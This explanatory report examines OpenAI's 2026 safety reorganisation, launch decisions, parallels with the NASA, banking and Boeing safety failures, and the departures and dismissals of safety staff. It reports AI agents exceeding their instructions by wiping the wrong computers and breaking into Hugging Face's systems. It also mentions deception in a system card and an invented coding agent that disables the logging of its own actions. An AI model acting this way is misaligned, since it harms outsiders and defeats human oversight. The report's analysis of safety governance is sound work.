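### Why OpenAI still released it

The Framework allows OpenAI to launch a model rated High if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that they were. It had added classifiers that monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity and can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scanned conversations and looked for suspicious patterns across them. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks.

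OpenAI also argued that the launch would improve security. Sol was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them, so defenders could repair their systems before attackers had equally good tools. That advantage depends on defenders acting quickly, and the company acknowledged that the opportunity might shrink as models improve.

None of this dealt directly with Sol's tendency to exceed instructions. Wiping the wrong computers is serious for the user but far below the Framework's threshold of thousands of casualties. The specific requirements for launching a High cyber model externally concern misuse by people. For the remaining problem, OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, particularly during long coding tasks.

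OpenAI made a more relevant promise after the sycophancy episode of 2025, when it said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, as possible reasons to block a launch. The GPT-5.6 system card contained examples of deception, but OpenAI considered them rare enough to launch the model. The promise included no numerical limit, so outsiders can't check whether the model passed narrowly or easily.

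Heidecke was still head of safety systems, or had only just told staff he was leaving, when OpenAI made this decision. Most of the testing must have taken place before the reorganisation, so the decision is not evidence of how the new structure works.

### Which steps the July merger could change

The merger affected the early steps of the process much more than the final ones.

| Step | Who is responsible | Possible effect of the merger |
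|---|---|---|
| Testing abilities and safeguards | Largely staff under Saachi Jain | Direct, because Jain reports to Mia Glaese |
| Overseeing the Framework | Safety Advisory Group and the "safety organization leader" | Direct if Glaese now fills that role |
| Recommending for or against a launch | Safety Advisory Group | Indirect, through its members' managers |
| Deciding | Sam Altman or his delegate | None on paper |
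| Reviewing the decision | Safety and Security Committee | None |

The research leaders under Jain cover exactly the Framework's three tracked categories, so the people who prepare much of the evidence for a launch work in the part of the company that Glaese now runs.

The advisory group's position is less certain. OpenAI has described it as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company, so some members probably report to Glaese, directly or through other managers. They can still give unwelcome advice, but a manager who influences their pay and promotion may also want the model to launch on time. This risk already existed before July if Heidecke reported to a research executive.

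Altman could also designate a research executive to make the final decision. The Framework already allowed this before the merger, and it is unclear whether he has done so.

Glaese's influence may grow most over safety during training, which the 2025 Framework covers only briefly below the Critical level. In August she told reporters that OpenAI had set requirements for safe development that varied with risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A manager with authority over research could enforce such requirements on a training run more easily than a separate safety team.

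Kolter's committee is outside this chain of command, and neither Chen nor Glaese can reduce its powers. But its members do not test models themselves. If staff understate a borderline result in a Capabilities Report, the advisory group, Altman and the committee will all start from that description unless one of them asks for another test.

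## What changes when safety teams report to a research executive

Since July 2026, the people who test OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities have reported through Saachi Jain to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for delivering research. Outsiders can judge some effects of this change only from how similar reporting lines work elsewhere.

### What a manager controls

Much of a manager's power over a safety team lies in routine decisions about its budget, hiring and performance ratings. Managers may disagree about whether a tester whose warnings have delayed two launches is valuable or a nuisance, and his colleagues will notice whether he gets promoted.

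Computing time can matter as much as money, because safety tests need the same kinds of chips as training. Running a coding agent through thousands of long simulated sessions may take machines away from a research experiment. The Superalignment team reportedly never received its promised share of computing time, so even a separate team with a strong mandate may depend on others for the resources it needs.

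Research managers can also influence who gets to use an unfinished model. Testers who receive a version two months before launch can ask for changes in its training, while those who see only the final version can mostly recommend filters, restrictions or a delay.

An objection normally goes first to the objector's manager, who can fix the problem, pass the objection up as an open dispute, or report the matter as settled. The lowest-ranking manager in charge of both teams usually settles a dispute between them. For example, Jain's staff might want more time for tests while the team that trained the model wants to launch. If Glaese runs both teams, she would decide. If she doesn't run the training team, which may well be the case, the dispute would go to Mark Chen, assuming she still reports to him.

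It is unknown whether Johannes Heidecke reported to Sam Altman, the chief executive, before July. If he did, disputes that used to reach Altman can now end inside the research organisation. Altman or his delegate still makes the final launch decision, but may not learn that anyone disagreed.

### The case for integration

Safety staff can change a model's behaviour most easily while researchers are still training it. The methods OpenAI developed under Heidecke all change behaviour during training. If testers and trainers share a manager, the testers can see early versions, learn what the training rewarded and choose their tests accordingly.

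Each handover between teams also takes time and loses detail. For example, a tester might report something odd, a manager might shorten the report, and an engineer in another department might receive two sentences with no example. The Next Web similarly wrote that central risk teams can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

Integration also makes it harder for researchers to treat safety as another department's job. An executive who is responsible for both a model's abilities and its behaviour can't blame a separate team when something goes wrong and, unlike a reviewer, she has the authority to fix it.

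A company could, in principle, guarantee a separate safety team early access to models and a fixed share of computing time without putting it under a research executive. But Superalignment shows that such a promise may not be kept when other managers need the same machines. Defenders of integration can reasonably argue that a research executive who wants the tests done is more useful than a written guarantee.

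### The case for independence

A research executive sees the downside of a delay immediately, but the benefit of caution is harder to see because nobody can point to an accident that did not happen. Even a conscientious manager may therefore come to prefer the more reassuring interpretation when the evidence supports two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a week's delay would cost a company $20 million, and that launching on time carries a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the company $200 million and other people $1 billion. The company's expected loss from launching is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it saves money by launching. If everyone's losses count, the expected loss is 5% of $1.2 billion, or $60 million, and the company should wait.

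Moving the safety team out of research solves only part of this. An independent head of safety who reports to the chief executive isn't bound by the research schedule, but the chief executive still faces the company's $10 million and $20 million. This independence helps most when a research manager's incentives are narrower than the company's, such as when she has promised a launch date. Protecting people outside the company requires someone with a duty beyond its profits, such as a regulator or OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

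A separate chain of command also gives staff a named person who can refuse to approve a launch. Employees can take concerns to that person, and after an accident, investigators can ask her why she approved the launch. The Next Web made this argument about the Preparedness team, which regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold accountable for its decisions.

At OpenAI, however, the head of safety systems had no formal veto even before July. So the merger could have removed at most an informal veto, which would have depended on Heidecke's standing with Altman and Chen. aidatumpoint argued that the new structure puts safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. That may be true of rank, but if research managers largely set that pace, safety staff are now closer to them and less free to oppose them.

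Independent reviewers have their own weaknesses. They may see only what the builders choose to show them, lack the skill to question it, or learn of a problem too late to do more than object.

### One finding, two weeks before a launch

Suppose a tester runs a new coding agent through 200 simulated tasks, two weeks before its launch. In six of them, the agent switches off the software that records its actions. That is 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Measuring it more precisely would take 5,000 more runs and four days on machines that a research team has booked. Retraining the agent would take another ten days.

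At a company where safety staff report to a research executive, the tester calls the engineer who trained the agent. By the next day they have found a likely cause, a training change that rewarded the agent for finishing quickly. The executive cancels the research team's booking, and on the sixth day the company knows that the true rate is about 2%.

Up to this point integration has worked very well. But retraining and retesting would delay the launch by about a week, and the executive has promised the date to her own boss. She decides that monitoring the agent from outside is enough protection. Her staff report to the company's release reviewers that the behaviour is rare and the safeguards are adequate, which is defensible. The tester disagrees, but they leave that out of the report, and the reviewers do not ask.

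At a second company, the head of safety reports to the chief executive. She asks the research department for training records and machines. The engineer has never met the tester and suspects that the simulation was unrealistic, and the research team wants to keep the machines it has booked. The extra runs start on the seventh day and end on the eleventh, and nobody has found the cause.

The head of safety objects in writing three days before the scheduled launch. The chief executive has a memo from each side and must choose between launching on time and a delay of unknown length. He may well launch, but he will know about the objection, and the company will have a record of it.

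The first company understood the fault better, but the second made a better-informed decision about who should accept the risk. Integration would probably work better when a fault is cheap to fix, while independence matters more when the fix is expensive and the evidence is easy to explain away.

The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Unfinished tests delay the launch if the company must first show that the agent is safe, but not if the tester must show that it is dangerous. Either company could adopt either rule.

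### NASA and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but NASA's managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures that could have shown it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

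The investigators blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. One office, the Space Shuttle Program, was responsible for schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). It also paid for the safety services NASA's space centres provided, so safety staff depended on the programme they oversaw for their livelihoods. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles and had to independently assess his own work before each launch.

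Exceptions had become routine. NASA listed 4,222 possible component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Safety staff attended the key meetings during Columbia's flight but were largely silent.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office that reported to the agency's head and had direct authority throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and its programmes still funded much of the safety work. The office looked independent on an organisation chart but could do little to stop a launch.

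The investigators compared NASA with organisations that separated safety decisions from schedules and costs. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch, reported a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But these figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and military and commercial rockets may differ in design, budget and experience.

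Some of the findings support integration. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from its mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. It also concluded that communication about the foam strike was poor mainly because the engineers assessing the damage had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The engineers estimated that the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in their test data, but in one briefing they put this crucial estimate at the bottom of a slide.

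The board's remedy combined the two approaches. It recommended a separate engineering authority that would set technical requirements, grant all waivers and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. The authority's engineers would control the standards as well as inspect other people's work.

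OpenAI closely resembles the old NASA if Glaese both sets the testers' budget and has launch dates to meet. But on paper her post is less powerful than the Shuttle Program was, because she can't excuse a model from the Preparedness Framework. Only Altman or his delegate can accept the remaining risk.

The board's remedy would also be harder for an AI company to copy. Shuttle engineers had detailed written specifications, so an independent authority could refuse to waive one. OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is much more open to interpretation.

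NASA's reporting lines were one of several causes of the Columbia disaster. The investigators also blamed the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters for budget and schedule strains, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The technical danger remained after the reforms. When NASA resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, Discovery's tank shed a large piece of foam from a different area, as BTW Media noted.

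### Banks in the 2008 financial crisis

Unlike accident inquiries, studies of banks can compare many companies under the same shock. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether it mattered whom a bank's chief risk officer reported to. They collected 2006 governance data on 372 US banks and measured the banks' share performance from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones, had full information on reporting lines.

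Shares in those 85 banks lost about 26% on average. The table compares the banks whose risk officers reported to the board or the chief executive with the other 72, after adjusting for size, capital and other differences.

| Risk officer reported to | Banks | Difference in share return | Difference in return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points better | 7 to 10 points better |
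| Chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points worse | 12 to 17 points worse |

The ranges cover the statistical models Aebi and colleagues tried. A difference of 24 points, or $24 more for every $100 invested, is very large. But it depends on seven banks, and a couple of unusual ones could change the result considerably.

The comparison group also makes the result hard to interpret. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse than those banks, the opposite of what we would expect if a higher reporting line always helped. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives put growth ahead of caution. It is also possible that banks taking bigger risks were more likely to appoint a senior risk officer, and then lost more money.

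The researchers acknowledged that differences they could not measure might explain their findings, and warned that a powerful risk officer might reduce profits in normal years. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. Just having a risk committee did not seem to help either, although banks whose committees met more often did better.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data on each bank but did not study reporting lines. They followed 72 bank holding companies, which owned 78% of US banking assets in 2007, and built a yearly index from six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's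 risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether the committee met unusually often.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical bank, this loss was 4.7% a day. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, fewer bad loans and better profits. The link with tail risk also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself in different years.

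One explanation is that strong risk managers restrained the traders. Another is that cautious banks both hire strong risk managers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for the second explanation. Banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in the following years. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole effect, but the researchers considered the two explanations very hard to separate.

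Jain would probably score low on this index, at least for rank, because she reports to a vice president. OpenAI has not published her pay.

Reporting directly to the board may help only if its members understand what they are told. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, reported that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. But Aebi and colleagues found that US banks with more directors from finance did no better, and did worse in some of the study's models, so financial experience may not be the same as the ability to oversee risk.

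These studies apply only loosely to AI companies. Neither study looked separately at risk officers who reported to the head of trading, the closest equivalent to a safety chief who reports to a research executive. Banks can also measure their losses in money every day, whereas AI companies have no common measure of danger. There are too few leading AI companies for a similar comparison, and share prices are a poor guide to harms that fall mainly on people outside the company. Still, the studies make it plausible that a safety chief's seniority, pay and access to directors affect how much risk a company takes.

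### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. The US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, as well as poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

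Some of the people who checked the aircraft for the FAA were Boeing employees. This arrangement lets a regulator use engineers who know the design well, but Boeing wanted the aircraft certified quickly. In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) called these conflicts of interest inherent. Managers made the pressure obvious, in one case by putting countdown clocks in conference rooms, Representative Rick Larsen said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

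But using company employees for certification can't be the whole explanation, since Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* described the practice as nearly universal in manufacturing. If embedded reviewers always gave in to their employers, such accidents would presumably be much more common.

Reviewers outside Boeing also failed. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Boeing also withheld crucial information from the FAA, so even a more determined regulator would have had incomplete information.

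Jain's testers are in a similar position to Boeing's certification staff, because the company that pays them also wants to launch what they test. The merger may have exposed Jain's testers more directly to the company's pressure to launch.

The board-level Safety and Security Committee is in a position closer to the FAA's, since it relies largely on OpenAI's staff for the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA had its own technical experts, and its managers could have listened to them.

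### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies use the three lines of defence model to divide responsibility for risk. In 2022, Jonas Schuett, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed adapting it for companies such as OpenAI (*Three lines of defense against risks from AI*).

| Line | Job | People at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads and the executives above them |
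| Second | Help the first line, monitor it and challenge it | Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff |
| Third | Check the other two independently | Internal auditors who report to the board |

Most directors work part-time and get much of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The third line, internal audit, exists to give them another source. Auditors could examine a model, commission outside attackers, or look for ways staff could evade a safety policy.

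Schuett thought that AI companies should generally avoid making technical safety teams the second line, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. On this view, it would be a mistake to count safety researchers as a check on the research executive they report to, though the reporting line itself is not necessarily a mistake.

Critics of the model say the second line can be too close to the people who make the profits, or lack the expertise to challenge them. They also say that several layers of oversight are expensive and can give a false sense of security, since everyone may assume somebody else has checked. Internal auditors have a reputation in some industries for arriving late and siding with management.

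Schuett replied that these problems come mostly from how companies apply the model, so they are reasons to improve it. This defence is fair, but it makes the model hard to test, because supporters can attribute any failure to poor application. Banks were already using versions of the model before the 2008 crisis.

The evidence is thin, as he acknowledged. In a 2015 global survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduced risk. The research on internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, a manager who has just had an audit may feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

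### Embedded staff with a separate reviewer

A company could combine integration and independence by keeping most safety staff in the research organisation and adding a small group outside it. That group would have its own budget, its own access to unfinished models and direct access to the board. In the invented case of the coding agent, the testers and the engineer would still find the cause within a day, and the separate group would see the raw results and the tester's disagreement before the launch.

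The second group adds little unless it does some of its own testing. Suppose the embedded staff miss 20 of every 100 serious faults. A separate group that runs its own tests might find ten of those 20, while one that only reads the embedded staff's report might find two. These invented figures illustrate why access to the model matters more than formal separation.

Under this arrangement, two groups may repeat each other's work, compete for computing time and slow down releases. Embedded staff might also become less careful because they expect the reviewers to catch their mistakes. A company could limit the extra work and computing time by having the second group repeat only the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, plus a few others that the group chooses without warning.

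Somebody must also decide what happens when the groups disagree. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to a shuttle launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others, so that any of the three could stop the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent group should have the power to halt preparations. An AI company could use a weaker version, in which the chief executive may overrule the safety reviewers but must give its board written reasons.

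OpenAI already has parts of such a system in the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. But no group described in the Preparedness Framework both runs its own tests and reports to the committee.

Outside testers could fill some of that gap, but Schuett pointed out that they may lack context, that companies may not want to show them unreleased research, and that an audit usually covers only one point in time. He therefore recommended using outside testers in addition to internal auditors. He suggested that a lab with no internal audit team could create one or give the job to at least one person.

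## Who left OpenAI's safety teams, and what they said

Most former members of OpenAI's safety teams have said little about why they left. Of the 15 people in the table below, three resigned and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, and OpenAI dismissed three others. Most of the rest left on polite terms or without a public explanation.

| Name | Role | Left | Stated reason | Next employer |
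|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, Superalignment co-lead | May 2024 | No complaint | Safe Superintelligence, which he cofounded |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-lead | May 2024 | Disagreed with leaders about priorities | Anthropic |
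| John Schulman | Head of alignment science | August 2024 | Wanted hands-on alignment research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy work |
| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | November 2024 | Wanted something new | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Andrea Vallone | Head of model policy | End of 2025 | None known | Anthropic |
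| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | July 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | July 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Summer 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| Tomek Korbak | Safety researcher | By 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher | By 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown |
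| Jasmine Wang | Safety programme manager | By 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown |
| David Robinson | Led transparency work on the safety team | By 3 October 2026 | Thought OpenAI was not careful enough | Unknown |

Some safety leaders changed jobs inside OpenAI instead of leaving, including three who had led preparedness work: Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and, in the second half of 2026, Dylan Scandinaro. OpenAI made Achiam chief futurist about five months before he left. A reassignment also takes a leader away from the team, but former colleagues can still ask that person for help.

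A former employee's silence is hard to interpret, particularly in the early cases. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them. People who left later were freer to speak, but many still owned shares in OpenAI or hoped to work elsewhere in a small industry.

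### Leike, Kokotajlo and the count of AGI safety staff

When he resigned, Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). He added that his long disagreement with the company's leaders had "reached a breaking point". In another post, which Lawfare quotes, he complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" in its last months.

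The complaint about computing power is stronger than the one about culture because outsiders can partly check it. Fortune's report that Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised supports Leike. Lawfare went further, concluding that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The shortage doesn't show that, because a company could worry about catastrophe and still promise more computing power than it was willing to take from its products.

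Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier. In August 2024, he estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. Fortune published the estimate along with the names of eight people who had left: Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo makes 11, which could account for most of the drop.

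The fall from 30 to 16 is a net change, so it could mean that 14 people left and nobody replaced them, or that 20 left and six arrived. Some may have moved to other work at OpenAI rather than left the company. The count also depends on whose work is considered AGI safety, and a former colleague might judge that differently from a manager.

OpenAI publicly answered Kokotajlo and other critics that summer by saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, but it did not address the numbers.

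Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left in late 2024, later called the race to build AGI a risky gamble. In an article about him, Nolan (2025) repeated Kokotajlo's August estimate that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left.

### Leavers with other reasons

Brundage falls between the critics and the people who simply wanted a different job. He wanted to study AI policy from outside the industry, with fewer limits on what he published. But he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, so moving to a competitor would not have addressed this concern.

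His exit influenced at least one other. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had worked closely with him, resigned after almost three and a half years at the company. She told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", Futurism reported. Departures like hers are not independent of each other, because several people may leave for the same reason when a leader goes and the company breaks up his team.

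Schulman said he left to focus on alignment and return to technical work, not because he lacked support at OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, where Weng also went. This second move makes it harder to read his departure from OpenAI as a criticism of the company.

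In a warm farewell, Sutskever called the company's progress miraculous, according to 金融界. He then cofounded a company that works only on safe superintelligence. He may have thought OpenAI was the wrong place for that work, but he did not say so when he left.

Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to Anthropic. They may have preferred its approach to safety, but Anthropic was also competing for a small number of experienced researchers and could offer them similar work. Vallone gave no public reason for leaving, so her choice of employer is weak evidence that she was unhappy at OpenAI.

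### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story did not name them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper later identified them as Korbak, Balesni and Wang, citing anonymous sources.

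OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day. In a statement, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not describe the information or name a recipient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

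Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the incident or to the three employees' communication with METR. The company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct.

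On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It described three quite different situations.

Korbak's case concerned METR. The letter says that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it, and that he had tried to follow the rules as they stood. According to Forlini, Korbak also wrote on X, "Talking to METR was my job," and said the company had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.

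Balesni had been asking several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable, meaning readable enough for people or software to spot misbehaviour. He had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's situation, which had nothing to do with an outside group, began when an executive gave her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it. The department didn't, so the executive's messages still appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

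The letter also answers rumours. All three deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Another rumour was that they had shared a memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

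OpenAI replied on X the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company called this a significant breach of trust and denied firing the three for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

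Korbak and Balesni do not deny talking to outsiders about sensitive work, and Wang does not deny opening the email. The dispute is over whether any of this broke the rules. OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the letter describes them as still changing. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and a description of the information. If Wang's account is accurate, the original report that confidential information went to an outside group cannot explain her dismissal.

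Achiam, who had left in July, made a similar point. According to the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he thought the public could not judge whether such a damaging step was justified without knowing what kind of information the three had mishandled.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's "head of safety" told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI had used that title for Saachi Jain in August, so the meeting was probably with her. An independent safety chief might also have dismissed him, but the reporting line matters because staff would find it harder to take a complaint about such a decision to their head of safety if she had helped carry it out. The three wrote to the oversight bodies instead.

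In their letter, the three mainly warned that unexplained dismissals make the remaining staff afraid to speak or to work with outsiders. They did not accuse OpenAI of punishing them for their views, and were more cautious about motive than some of the coverage. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, to write clear rules for working with outside groups, and to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Wang was blunter on X, warning colleagues that anyone who raised concerns "could be next".

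The dismissals could plausibly discourage other researchers from sharing safety concerns, even if OpenAI was right to make them. A researcher who wants to tell METR about a flaw may not know which details the company considers secret. If the penalty for guessing wrong is dismissal, the safest choice is to say nothing. A clear written rule about what researchers may share would reduce this problem with little loss of confidentiality.

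In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers who worked with the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner later disputed the company's account. Companies in every industry dismiss people for leaking, so two such episodes in two and a half years are not by themselves evidence of retaliation.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman at the end of the month to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to continue the company's pause on a model until independent oversight existed. "Whistleblower" is an awkward word for the three, who describe what they did as their ordinary jobs, not as exposing wrongdoing.

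### David Robinson's essay

Robinson published his essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals. TechCrunch reported no connection between the essay and the dismissals. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 爱范儿 adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build.

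Robinson's main argument was about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

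Learning from failures works when they are small and reversible. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although that may have been too late for some users. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, it harms outsiders before anyone at OpenAI can learn from the failure.

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

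The comparison has limits. Reactor engineers know what temperature and pressure their equipment can withstand, so they can set a safety margin and check it. Robinson himself described the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values as coarse. People from aviation could teach OpenAI how to plan for human error and investigate near misses, but they couldn't supply the reliable measurements that AI still lacks.

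Robinson put less faith in new rules than many critics do, and more in changing company culture. He also doubted that a company would change by itself, writing that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider large changes. He therefore wanted stronger outside incentives for safety. Mark Chen had described a similar pace to staff in July, but as a reason to coordinate safety work more closely with research. Robinson's experience suggests that closer coordination would not be enough if everyone involved remained short of time.

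Robinson does not blame the merger in the passages that reporters quoted. He spent most of his time at OpenAI before it, including about two years when Heidecke led Safety Systems. His criticism is therefore better evidence of a long-standing problem than of anything that changed in July.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said OpenAI paused training or held models back when necessary, and that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. The company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week after the model failed internal safety tests, which supports his statement about holding models back. His quoted reply did not address Robinson's point about staff experience.

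Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was "mine alone". Some readers online responded that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience should say how much they had made there. Money could make it easier to leave and speak out, but it does not show whether the criticism is correct. Staff who remain also have a financial reason to keep quiet.

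### Why the list cannot show a rate

Articles about Heidecke's exit often listed earlier departures. Business Insider's list, which 金融界 translated, named eight leaders who had left safety teams. Such lists suggest that OpenAI loses safety staff unusually quickly, but they can't establish it because they leave out team size. Six departures in a year is a rate of 30% for a team averaging 20 people and 10% for one averaging 60. The lists also include only people prominent enough for a reporter to notice.

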